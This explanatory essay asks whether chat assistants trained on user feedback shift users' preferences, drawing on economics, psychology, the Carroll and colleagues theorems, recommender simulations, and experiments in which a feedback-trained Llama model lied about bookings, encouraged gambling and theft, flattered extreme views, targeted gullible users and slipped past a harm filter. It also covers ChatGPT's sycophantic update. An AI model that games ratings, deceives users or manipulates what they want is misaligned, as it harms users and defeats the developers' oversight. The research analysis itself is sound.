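# Measuring whether conversational assistants shift users' preferences over months of use

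## What it would mean for an assistant to change what a user wants

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions, draft text and give advice in ordinary language. Their developers tune them partly on user reactions, such as ratings, choices between two replies and continued use. An assistant can score better on these signals by giving people more of what they want or, in principle, if people come to want what it already gives. Before chatbots, economists argued about the same worry in advertising, and computer scientists argued about it in feeds of recommended posts and videos.

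Take an invented user, Joan, who runs a small catering firm and starts using an assistant in January. Now and then the app shows her two replies side by side and asks which she prefers. Often one is agreeable (her price for the wedding looks fine, and here is a nicer way to put it) and the other is blunt (the price will lose her money). In January she picks the agreeable reply 8 times in 20. In July she picks it 13 times in 20. Suppose this is more than chance. At least six things could explain it:

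- The assistant improved. A new version writes agreeable replies with more substance in them, so the July pairs are not like the January pairs.
- Joan learned to prompt. She now puts her costs into the question and works out a sounder price first, so the agreeable reply is more often the correct one.
- She learned which replies to trust. Several blunt replies turned out to be wrong about catering margins, and she stopped taking a harsh tone as a sign of accuracy.
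- Her tasks or her life changed. In January she was setting prices; in July she is writing to a bereaved client.
- She answers the question differently. "Which do you prefer?" used to mean "which is more accurate?" to her, and now it means "which would I rather read?"
- She wants something else. With the same task and the same facts in front of her, she now ranks agreement above correction, and in January she did not.

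Several of these can be true at once, and they look alike in a record of her clicks. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a proposal for personalising language models from users' past feedback, addresses a similar problem. A single request for a change may reflect the next step of a task, a new topic or a factual correction rather than a lasting preference. *UPSHIFT* averages over many interactions, on the hypothesis that the passing causes vary while the preference recurs. Averaging should help with changes of topic, but it does little about learning, because once Joan has decided that blunt replies are unreliable, that decision affects every choice she makes afterwards.

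### Preference, belief and skill

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks X above Y. Measurement requires one more condition, so a preference here is how a person ranks options when they know what the options are like. A belief is something the person takes to be true, such as that the blunt reply has the margins right. An expectation is a belief about the future, such as how useful the next reply will be. A skill is an ability to get a result, such as writing a prompt that produces a usable menu. User learning means that a person comes to know more about what the assistant can do, or gets better at using it, while their preferences stay the same.

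An example shows why the condition about knowledge matters. Suppose an agreeable reply is always worth 6 to Joan and a wrong blunt reply is worth 0. The expected value of a blunt reply she has not yet checked is then its value if right multiplied by the chance that it is right.

| | Value of a blunt reply if right | Chance that it is right | Blunt reply, unchecked | Agreeable reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
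| January | 10 | 80% | 8 | 6 |
| July, if her belief changed | 10 | 50% | 5 | 6 |
| July, if her preference changed | 5 | 80% | 4 | 6 |

She picks the agreeable reply in both versions of July. Convincing her that this particular blunt reply is right would show which change had occurred. She would go back to the blunt reply if only her belief had changed, because it would score 10 against the agreeable reply's 6. If her preference had changed, the blunt reply would score only 5, and she would still pick the agreeable one. Philosophers call the first kind of change doxastic and the second valuational.

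Learning a skill can also change a preference, though. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, treat preference, capability (their word for skill) and behaviour as distinct but causally linked. On average people prefer activities they find easier, and behaviour often produces a new preference. Joan may learn to plan menus with the assistant and then come to like planning them that way. Her learning would have helped cause her new preference, so an analyst who subtracted everything that learning contributed would subtract part of the change under study.

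### Changed compared with what?

Joan would have changed somewhat between January and July without any assistant, because people get older, busier and more or less sure of themselves. A preference shift is therefore the difference between a person's ranking and what it would have been without the assistant, or with a different assistant. The change that would have happened anyway is called natural drift.

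Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write this comparison as a formula. They track a person's preferences (θ) separately from the person's beliefs, and define the shift at time t as

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

where π is the way the assistant behaves, π₀ is a baseline, E is an expected value and d is some measure of distance. January does not appear in the formula at all. Both terms refer to the same date, and one of them describes a July that did not happen, so nobody can read the shift off one person's history. There is also a trap in applying the formula to a group: if half the users move towards blunt replies and half move equally far towards agreeable ones, the averages stay put and the shift comes out as zero.

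Whether an assistant has changed what a user wants depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For Joan, "no assistant" might mean asking her sister, who is kind about everything. An assistant could then leave Joan keener on flattery than a blunter assistant would, but less keen on it than her sister would.

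A before-and-after comparison can even hide a shift. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users of a recommendation feed and approximated natural drift by giving some of them random recommendations. Recommenders that maximised engagement pushed users in the opposite direction to this drift, so the users' distance from their starting point understated the recommenders' effect. The experiment did not involve real people or a chatbot, but it still illustrates the problem.

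### Do tastes change at all?

On one well-known view in economics, Joan's tastes need not have changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and looking for changes in costs and incomes to explain apparent changes in taste.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want, which looks like a growing taste. Stigler and Becker instead assume a constant taste for music appreciation, which people produce from listening time and trained ability. Past listening builds up that ability, a stock the two economists call consumption capital. With more of it, an hour of listening yields more appreciation. People then consume more appreciation because each unit takes less time to produce.

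They explain habit similarly. Comparing suppliers takes effort, so a sensible buyer compares once, buys from the same place for a while, and then compares again. The buyer should wait longer between comparisons when comparing takes a lot of effort relative to the value of the purchase, and when the results go out of date slowly. They argue that advertising changes what people believe they will get from a product, "correctly or incorrectly", but does not change their tastes.

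Joan's July choices could likewise come from skill and habit alone. Six months of practice have made the assistant more productive for her, and she stopped comparing its agreeable replies with blunt ones after some early checks, because checking every reply is tedious. Even if her tastes are stable, though, the change is not necessarily good for her. Stigler and Becker allow that knowledge may be "real or fancied", and that consumption capital can also shrink, as in their account of heroin. If the assistant has persuaded Joan that her prices are fine when they are not, she has acquired a false belief and her preferences have not changed.

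Many psychologists start from the opposite view, that people often build a preference while answering a question about it. Slovic reached this conclusion in *The Construction of Preference*, after reviewing two decades of experiments. In one study, players at a Las Vegas casino saw two bets. The safer one gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The riskier one gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average. When players had to choose, they split about evenly between the two. When they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they put the higher price on the riskier one about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of the people who had chosen the safer one. Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it imprecisely, whereas people who choose give more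 weight to the odds.

If a change of question can reverse a ranking within one sitting, a developer who asked Joan to choose in January and to give star ratings in July would have learned very little. It is also doubtful that she had a ranking to begin with, since eight out of 20 is close to chance. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, experience changes preferences most readily when they are weak or uncertain at the outset. Few people have firm views on how blunt a chatbot should be before they have used one, so Joan might be better described as having acquired a preference than as having changed one. It still counts as a preference shift if a different assistant would have left her with a different ranking.

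Economists tried hard to eliminate the casino result, mostly without success. Slovic reports two studies that did eliminate it, using experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who uses an assistant for months gets plenty of repetition but patchy feedback and almost no penalties, so it is hard to guess from this research whether their preferences would become stable. If they do, the user will have practised mostly on options that the assistant wrote.

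Neither side has a conclusive argument. Stigler and Becker say that their thesis cannot be proved directly and that economists should judge it by its usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that changes of belief can account for every apparent change of preference, and lists reasons to think that some changes are real: successful explanations that rely on them, behaviour that varies with hormones and blood sugar, people's own experience of growing out of things, and ideas such as self-restraint that make little sense otherwise. Researchers studying assistants can mostly avoid the dispute by testing whether two groups of users who know the same things about two replies rank them differently after using different assistants. Skill at enjoying something remains a difficult case. A trained listener knows exactly what a concert offers and ranks it higher than before. Stigler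 and Becker would count that skill as capital, but under the definition used here the higher ranking is a changed preference.

### How developers tune assistants on user reactions

User reactions enter the process in three main ways. The oldest is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer pays people to read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, trains a second model to predict their picks, and then adjusts the assistant towards replies that the second model scores highly. These judges are usually not the product's users, and they don't assess how six months of such replies would affect anyone.

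The second source is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the developer's reward signals score a model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and affirmed users whether or not this was warranted. The company wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

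The last step before a general release is a product test. A small number of users get the new version, and the developer compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use with everyone else's. The test doesn't adjust the model directly, but it determines which version is released, so it also selects for whatever users react well to. The April update had looked good in this test.

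That was OpenAI's practice in spring 2025. The company said it was always trying new signals, so the mix has probably changed since. Its diagnosis at the time is relevant to changes over months. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use evolves.

### The easier-to-please hypothesis

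Some wants are easier to satisfy than others. For recommendation feeds, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues give two reasons: more content may be available for one taste than for another, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Similarly, an assistant can satisfy Joan more easily if she wants agreement than if she wants correction, because correcting her requires being right about catering margins.

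The easier-to-please hypothesis says that assistants optimised on user reactions move users towards wants that are cheaper to satisfy. It does not require anyone to intend this, at the company or in the machine. It makes three claims, and each could fail separately:

1. Users' preferences move. Their rankings change even when they know what the options are like.
2. The assistant causes the movement. The rankings end up somewhere they would not have gone without it, or with a different assistant.
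3. The movement is towards what is easier to supply.

Evidence for the first two claims does not establish the third. For example, six months with a good assistant might leave Joan impatient with any reply that lacks figures and sources. The assistant would have shifted her preferences, but it would have made her harder to please. Testing the third claim also requires a measure of "easier" that does not depend on what users end up liking, because otherwise any shift would confirm it. One possible measure is how often a user accepts replies from a weaker model.

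The difference between changing a preference and changing a belief is easy to lose in the theoretical literature. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health and supports her old diet, and she ends up content. The paper's model combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", which is enough to show that the training rewards the soothing, but not whether Alice now cares less about her health or has come to think that fast food does her little harm. Her preference has shifted only in the first case, since in the second, accurate information about her diet might make her want to eat healthily again.

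## Why maximising user reactions can reward changing the user

Alice's assistant soothed her worries because she gave it better scores when soothed than when nagged. Carroll and colleagues, who introduced Alice in a 2024 paper, built a mathematical model to find out when training rewards such behaviour in general. They started from the Markov decision process, the usual way to describe a problem that a machine learns to solve through trial and reward.

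A Markov decision process has states (S), actions (A), a transition function (T) and a reward function (R). At each step the system takes an action and receives a reward, and the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy (π) is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. The reward function stays the same throughout, so using it to represent what a user likes means assuming that the user's preferences don't change.

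### Letting the user change

The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process drops that assumption. It adds a set Θ of conditions that the user might be in, and each condition θ has its own reward function, Rθ. The transition function becomes

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

which gives the probability of the next state and of the user's next condition, given the current ones and the assistant's action. For Joan, s might be a half-finished quote for a wedding, a the assistant's reply about her price, and θ the way she judges replies. The reply can change the quote, and it can also change how she judges the next reply.

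Here θ is the combined "cognitive state" from Alice's case, so it covers more than the θ in Kanwal and Tran's formula and can change without a change in preference.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that never acts, whose policy they write as π_noop (for "no operation"):

- Natural drift, which they call natural reward evolution, is the probability distribution over sequences of user conditions, θ₀ to θ_H₋₁, under the inactive policy.
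- A policy influences the user if it produces a different distribution: P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop).
- An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the user.

Comparing whole distributions rather than averages prevents opposite movements by different users from cancelling out. But the definition is very broad. An assistant that taught Joan to read a balance sheet would count as influencing her if she then judged its replies differently. Pure side effects count too, so "incentive" means only that the best-scoring policies all change the user, not that the system plans to. Carroll and colleagues also admit that inaction is hard to define in practice.

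### A worked example

The main example concerns Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories and does not want to see any. At each step the system can show him some or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural condition. Bob scores each showing at −100 in his natural condition and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. For doing nothing while Bob is in his natural condition, the table uses a score of 10 a step, taken from a companion example with the same mathematical structure.

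| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system shows theories at every step | Total if it never does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 6 | 400 | 60 |

By the second step, the system has made up its initial loss, and from the third step it does better by converting Bob than by leaving him alone. His objection counts toward the total only once because he no longer holds it by the second step.

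A stronger objection would only delay the result. If natural Bob scored the first showing at −1,000, converting him would still increase the total reward from the thirteenth step. Perhaps his penalty should grow with the horizon, since he would presumably object more to longer captivity. Carroll and colleagues answer that this amounts to strategic voting between two versions of Bob. Converted Bob could raise his scores in reply, natural Bob could raise his penalty again, and this could continue indefinitely.

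In the companion example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has energy she is glad of the nudges. Most people will feel differently about Diana and Bob, although the equations are the same. So the model can show that an objective rewards influence, but not whether that influence is acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues also give a small example that bears directly on the easier-to-please hypothesis. A user has an ordinary condition and an influenced one, and scores the system's two actions as follows:

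| User's condition | Score for doing nothing | Score for the influencing action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced | 25 | 20 |

In both conditions, the user prefers that the system do nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, but influencing the user for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because an influenced user scores everything higher.

Joan now rates more generously, but her preferences have not shifted under the definition used here, since the ranking is the same in both rows. Psychologists call a change in how someone uses a rating scale a response shift. Training on ratings can reward making Joan a more generous rater just as it can reward making her want cheaper things, and a developer who looked only at her average rating could not tell which had happened.

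### When influence pays in the long run

Theorem 1 in the 2024 paper generalises Bob's case under restrictive assumptions. There are finitely many states and two user conditions, an original one (θ₀) and a changed one (θ₁). The result of every action is certain. The user changes only if the system takes a particular action in a particular reachable state, and the change is permanent.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step in the very long run, when the system follows policy π from state s with the user in condition θ, and the user's condition at each moment determines the score. Let s₁ be the state just after the change, and Π₀ the set of policies that never change the user. Suppose some policy π satisfies

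r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive ε, where the maximum runs over all π′ in Π₀. Then for any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy changes the user.

If the system can satisfy the changed user even slightly better per step than it could ever satisfy the original one, then changing the user eventually earns more total reward. The proof works because the reward lost in making the change is fixed, while the gain grows in proportion to the horizon. Suppose an assistant loses 500 points of approval in total while getting Joan to prefer agreement, and then earns half a point more per reply. It recovers the loss after 1,000 replies, or 50 days at 20 replies a day.

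How much the theorem implies about real users depends on whether they meet its conditions. People do change back. Bob does too, and influencing him still increases the system's reward, but only because the system keeps showing him theories and he keeps rewarding it for that. The gain must also last, so if Joan enjoyed agreement for a month and then tired of it, the long-run average would show no advantage. The theorem also assumes that scores from two versions of the same person can be added on a single scale, which philosophers dispute. It shows that a system can be rewarded for changing users without malice or a strange objective, but it cannot show that any actual user is easier to satisfy after changing.

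### Whose evaluation should count?

In Bob's example the system answers to whoever Bob is at the time. The obvious repair is to let somebody else do the scoring, such as Bob as he was at the start. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, of which these four are the closest to common training methods:

| Objective | What training maximises | What it rewards in Bob's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
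| Current evaluation | Sum of R(θₜ), each step scored by the user at that step | Converting him, if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Initial evaluation | Sum of R(θ₀), every step scored by the user at the start | Leaving him alone if he starts out natural; keeping him converted if he starts out converted |
| Final evaluation | Sum of R(θ_H), every step scored by the user at the end | Converting him, even with a horizon of one |
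| One step | R(θₜ) for the next step only | Leaving natural Bob alone; continuing to show theories to converted Bob |

Recommendation feeds trained over long horizons match the first row most closely, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. A chatbot would also match it if users rated every reply and training added up the ratings over a conversation.

Scoring by the initial evaluation removes the reward for winning over the scorer, but it has other problems, including lock-in. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot that learned at the outset what he approves of. If he approved of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot goes on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because if the chatbot has kept him in the same condition, he may repeat his old answer.

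This objective can also push people away from where they started. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. If outcomes are scored by his initial ambition, the best policy is to encourage him to become a poet and keep him one, even though his later self scores every step at −10.

The final evaluation is the most permissive of the four, because the system can influence the preferences used to judge it. On one reading, reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this kind of evaluation within a single reply. The rater judges after reading the whole text, so the text can earn a better score by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information. This influence occurs over a minute or so and affects a paid rater, but it could still teach a model habits that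 it later uses with Joan.

### Why a short horizon is not enough

Bob's table suggests training on one step at a time as an easy precaution. This protects natural Bob but fails in the paper's clickbait example. There, misleading headlines get more immediate engagement than honest news, but they leave the user disillusioned, which lowers the score of everything shown afterwards. A one-step system always shows clickbait to a user who is not yet disillusioned, because its score excludes the later loss. A system with a longer horizon shows news, at least until the last step, when clickbait scores higher because there are no later steps to affect. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

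The clickbait user ends up harder to please. One-step training rewards replies that work now, so any lasting effect on the user is accidental and could make them easier or harder to please. The clickbait case therefore shows influence but doesn't support the third claim of the easier-to-please hypothesis, that users' preferences move towards what is easier to supply. Long-horizon training supports that claim much better, because it rewards influence that makes the user more satisfied later.

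Carroll and colleagues separate three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because five-step training cannot include a ten-step attempt at persuasion. It gives influence more time to make up for early losses, as with Bob, and it includes delayed losses in the score, as with clickbait. Together, these effects can favour influence only at intermediate horizons. In one of their constructed cases, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influencing loses 10 in each of the first two steps and then gives 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards. Influence is the better policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Extending the horizon from 3 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence, which a further extension to 20 would remove. Different kinds of influence also have different thresholds, so a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might be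 long enough to reward habit-forming patterns of recommendation.

### Evidence from recommender systems

Research on chatbots takes most of this argument from work on recommendation feeds. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with an assumption often made in machine learning, that an algorithm has no effect on the data it will receive. A feed does affect its data, because it can change what users like or drive users away. Krueger and colleagues named this effect auto-induced distributional shift.

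The two routes are easy to confuse in usage data. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 100 users prefer agreeable replies and 50 prefer blunt ones. If 30 of those who prefer blunt replies stop using the assistant, the share of remaining users who prefer agreeable ones rises from 50% to 71%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A developer who rewards retention or average ratings might be pleased with either result.

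Krueger and colleagues then asked when a learning algorithm would exploit such a shift to score better. They wrote "unit tests", simple checks for whether an algorithm does so, and built a toy model of content recommendation. An algorithm can have an incentive without acting on it, but they found that changes to the training method could make it act. One such change was adding meta-learning, in which a second, outer learning process adjusts the first. Meta-learning and Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action, both sometimes failed the tests, but passed with a mitigation that the researchers proposed. In the toy recommender, strong meta-learners improved their performance by shifting their own users. Limiting how far ahead the inner algorithm looks therefore does not rule out this behaviour, because the outer process can still reward it.

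Kasirzadeh and Evans called the deliberate-looking version of this "user tampering". They built a simple Q-learning recommender for political content. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) reports that the recommender learned to tamper with users' preferences when the simulated users became more polarised after seeing opposing views. That reaction was based on a 2018 study of social media, so the simulation had at least one link to real behaviour, but the finding is still limited to political opinion and simulated users.

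Carroll and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to compare one-step and long-horizon training. They represented each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle, and engagement was higher the more closely the two matched. All users began near 130°. At each step, a user saw a selection of items, picked one with some randomness, and then adopted new preferences that were a compromise between what they currently liked and what would be more convenient to like, given what the feed seemed likely to offer. Users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from users who moved there.

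The researchers scored each recommender's choices by users' preferences at the time, by their starting preferences, and by the preferences they would have had under natural drift alone.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by natural-drift preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
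| Long-horizon with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the one-step version by gathering users in one region of the circle, where they liked things they would earlier have valued at close to zero. The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. Adding the second and third scores to the training objective prevented most of the shift, but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a company might well hesitate to accept it.

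They also tested whether a developer could detect the shift without observing users' preferences directly. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, then used it to estimate the scores. The estimates put the recommenders with and without penalties in the right order, but were too high for the worst one, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender. Its estimated score was 1.28 by users' starting preferences, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 by their natural-drift preferences, when the true score was −1.09.

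The simulation's results depend on its assumptions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users. They also gave their simulated users a tendency to adopt convenient preferences, which is close to assuming the easier-to-please hypothesis. The experiment shows that a recommender trained in the ordinary way learns to make users easier to please when that is possible. Only experiments with people can show whether it is possible with Joan.

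### Can single-reply training reward slow changes?

One objection to applying this argument to chatbots is that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its standard form, treats a whole reply as one action and scores it by itself. What happens to the user afterwards doesn't affect the score, so training can't reward a reply for changing the user in a way that improves their reactions six months later. Since the raters are usually not the users, a user's preferences could completely reverse without altering any reward.

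The objection is right about that one stage of training, but it does not rule out influence within a single step. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can guess what a person wants to hear and say it while "only reasoning over a single step". Training on whole conversations would extend the horizon, but only to the end of the conversation, and in 2024 they did not know whether such training, with ratings at every turn, was common practice. The argument that training can reward changing users over months depends on what happens around the training.

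Their reply concerns systems that choose one action at a time but score it by a long-term result, such as whether the user is still a customer. The developer repeats a loop:

1. Train a model to predict the long-term result from the current situation and a possible action.
2. In each new situation, take the action with the highest prediction.
3. Deploy the system and record what users do.
4. Retrain the prediction model on the new records and go back to step 2.

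The long-term result includes any effect the action had on the user, so an action that changes users in a way that improves that result gets a higher prediction and becomes more common, even though nothing in the loop plans ahead. Steps 2 and 4 together form a standard reinforcement learning method, which alternates between improving a policy and measuring how good it is. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop converges on the same policy that explicit long-horizon training would find. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system is the longest horizon among its metrics. They cite YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos one at a time by how long each would keep a person watching in that session.

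An assistant could drift in the same way. Suppose a developer finds that 70% of small-business owners who get agreeable replies in their first week are still using the product after 90 days, compared with 66% of those who get blunt ones. So it makes the next version more agreeable. The data for the version after that come from people who have had three months of agreement, and if some of them now find correction irritating, the retention gap widens, even if no one at the company knows why.

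The process in this example would also be slow, since a 90-day result allows about four full rounds a year, and developers change their models for other reasons in the meantime. It is also hard to tell how much one reply among hundreds contributed to a user's decision to stay. Carroll and colleagues list similar problems for recommenders: the predictions are difficult to get right, the environment keeps changing, and real systems filter and reorder their output in ways the proof does not cover.

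Product tests avoid the problem of crediting single replies, since they compare whole versions of an assistant. But choosing among a few candidates every month or so exerts far less pressure than training, which makes many small adjustments. A test that ends after two weeks also can't measure a change that takes three months, unless some early sign predicts it. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update shows that a sycophantic version can do well on ratings and patterns of use in the short run, but it is not evidence that such tests have ever selected for a slow change in what people want.

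The argument about retraining is a proof about an idealised recommender and extends to product tests only by analogy. Carroll and colleagues offer no field data, and they say that nobody has yet studied how much the practical obstacles weaken the effect. Researchers can quickly test only the short-run part of the argument. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a language model trained to earn a thumbs-up from users, which very rarely produced troubling behaviour.

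## What assistants learn when user feedback is the reward

A model can be troublesome on rare occasions and still be so systematically, if it saves the behaviour for a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this in what seems to be the first controlled test of such training on a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated a cycle:

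1. The model replies to a batch of simulated users.
2. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

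The researchers ran this cycle in four kinds of environment, with conversations of one or two turns, until the ratings stopped rising.

| Environment | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket or table; the booking tool fails, out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
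| Action advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | A political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all cases, with the exception of some action-advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

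In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. That is implausible for therapy conversations, because many people would appreciate hearing a hard truth from a therapist. The researchers therefore added users who rated sensibly. Background notes described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and gave everyone else ordinary advice.

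In another run, the clue was arbitrary, and the model learned to target exploitable users even faster. Half the users were exploitable, and the only clue was that they liked red instead of blue. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model had to infer from the conversation which users were exploitable. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

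### Serving, gaming and changing

The assistant's score from Joan, the caterer, may rise for different reasons. The assistant may be serving her by giving her more of what she already prefers, such as a price that covers her costs. It may be gaming her feedback by getting a thumbs-up she would take back if she knew the facts, for example by falsely saying it has reserved a venue. Or it may be changing her preferences, so that she ranks the same replies differently given the same facts.

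The lies about bookings are clearly a way of gaming the feedback. Strong agreement with a user's politics is closer to serving the user, because these simulated users wanted agreement from the start. Therapy talk is harder to classify, because a man who wants to gamble gets the support he asked for but might rate it much lower if he could see where it led. Williams and colleagues call all three "feedback gaming". They rejected the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in preferences or values.

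The experiment demonstrates serving and gaming, but it could not have detected a change in users' preferences. Training never updated how the rating model judged replies. Each conversation began with a new user and ended after a turn or two, and nothing carried over to the next. Higher ratings could therefore come only from different replies or from events within a single conversation.

The researchers tried conversations of up to 10 steps, which might have matched the theory more closely, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond what one or two steps had produced. They blame a weak training method, which is plausible, but their experiments still don't support the prediction about long horizons.

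Action advice comes closest to changing the user. In one case, a user stressed by work asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the assistant replies, another model estimates how likely the user is to play, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. A user who plays has a good time and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant's first reply therefore affects what happens to the user, which in turn affects later ratings, much as in the theoretical models.

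Showing a preference shift would require measuring how users ranked bingo against other ways of relaxing, which nobody did. The researchers also wrote the pleasant experience into the simulation, and they acknowledge that harmful actions would not usually improve later feedback. The assistant persuaded users partly by leaving out the drawbacks, so much of its influence may have been on their beliefs rather than their preferences.

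### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix examples from standard safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on those tests. The tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway, since a model trained with users of whom 2% were exploitable scored the same as the original model.

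The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, filter out conversations it judged harmful before the assistant could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot.

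The filter removed much of the obvious harm from the training data for therapy talk and political questions, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini would probably catch more, but it would still need a cutoff, and training would favour whatever narrowly passed that cutoff and scored well.

### Hearts from real users

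Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with real users. Williams and colleagues note that this would be expensive and, in settings like theirs, would raise ethical problems. The closest test is in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), in which Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the "Love" reactions that people leave in the Meta AI chatbot.

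About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a model on a million past examples to predict which replies would get one, and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in training.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 10,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
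| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 11 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Heavy | 12.8 | −16% | 2.8% |

The heavily trained version received 28% more hearts. Its replies were more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. If people simply like a cheerful tone, this change serves them. The model also learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. This looks more like gaming the reward, and in one case the model said goodbye repeatedly to someone typing gibberish.

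Han and colleagues' margin of error puts the increase between about 19% and 37%. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is larger.

As in the simulation, this training optimised the chatbot against a fixed model of how users react. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Users' reactions were evidently stable enough for the predictor to rank versions well. But the correlation could have been just as high if reactions had shifted in the same way among users of every version.

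### ChatGPT in April 2025 and afterwards

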